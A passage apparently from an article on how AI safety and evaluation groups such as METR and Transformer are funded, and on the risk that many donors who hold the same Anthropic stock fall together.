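Strict rules can also increase the field's reliance on Anthropic money, because if METR turns away donors whom other evaluators accept, the others can grow faster. Rules about direct gifts also may not cover money that passes through an adviser. Tarbell won't take donations from Anthropic's staff, but Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, which is looking for donors like them. Transformer disclosed this and still published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient.

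Many groups are looking for a wider range of funders. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having many donors reduces only some risks. If 200 Anthropic employees each gave $30,000 a year, they would supply the $6 million in the earlier example, and the charity could offend several of them and still keep most of its funding. A fall in the share price would still affect all 200 at once. A single foundation with its money in bonds would remove that risk, but it could end the whole grant over one report. A charity that wants to be free to call for a pause needs several funders who don't all own the same stock or take the same advice.
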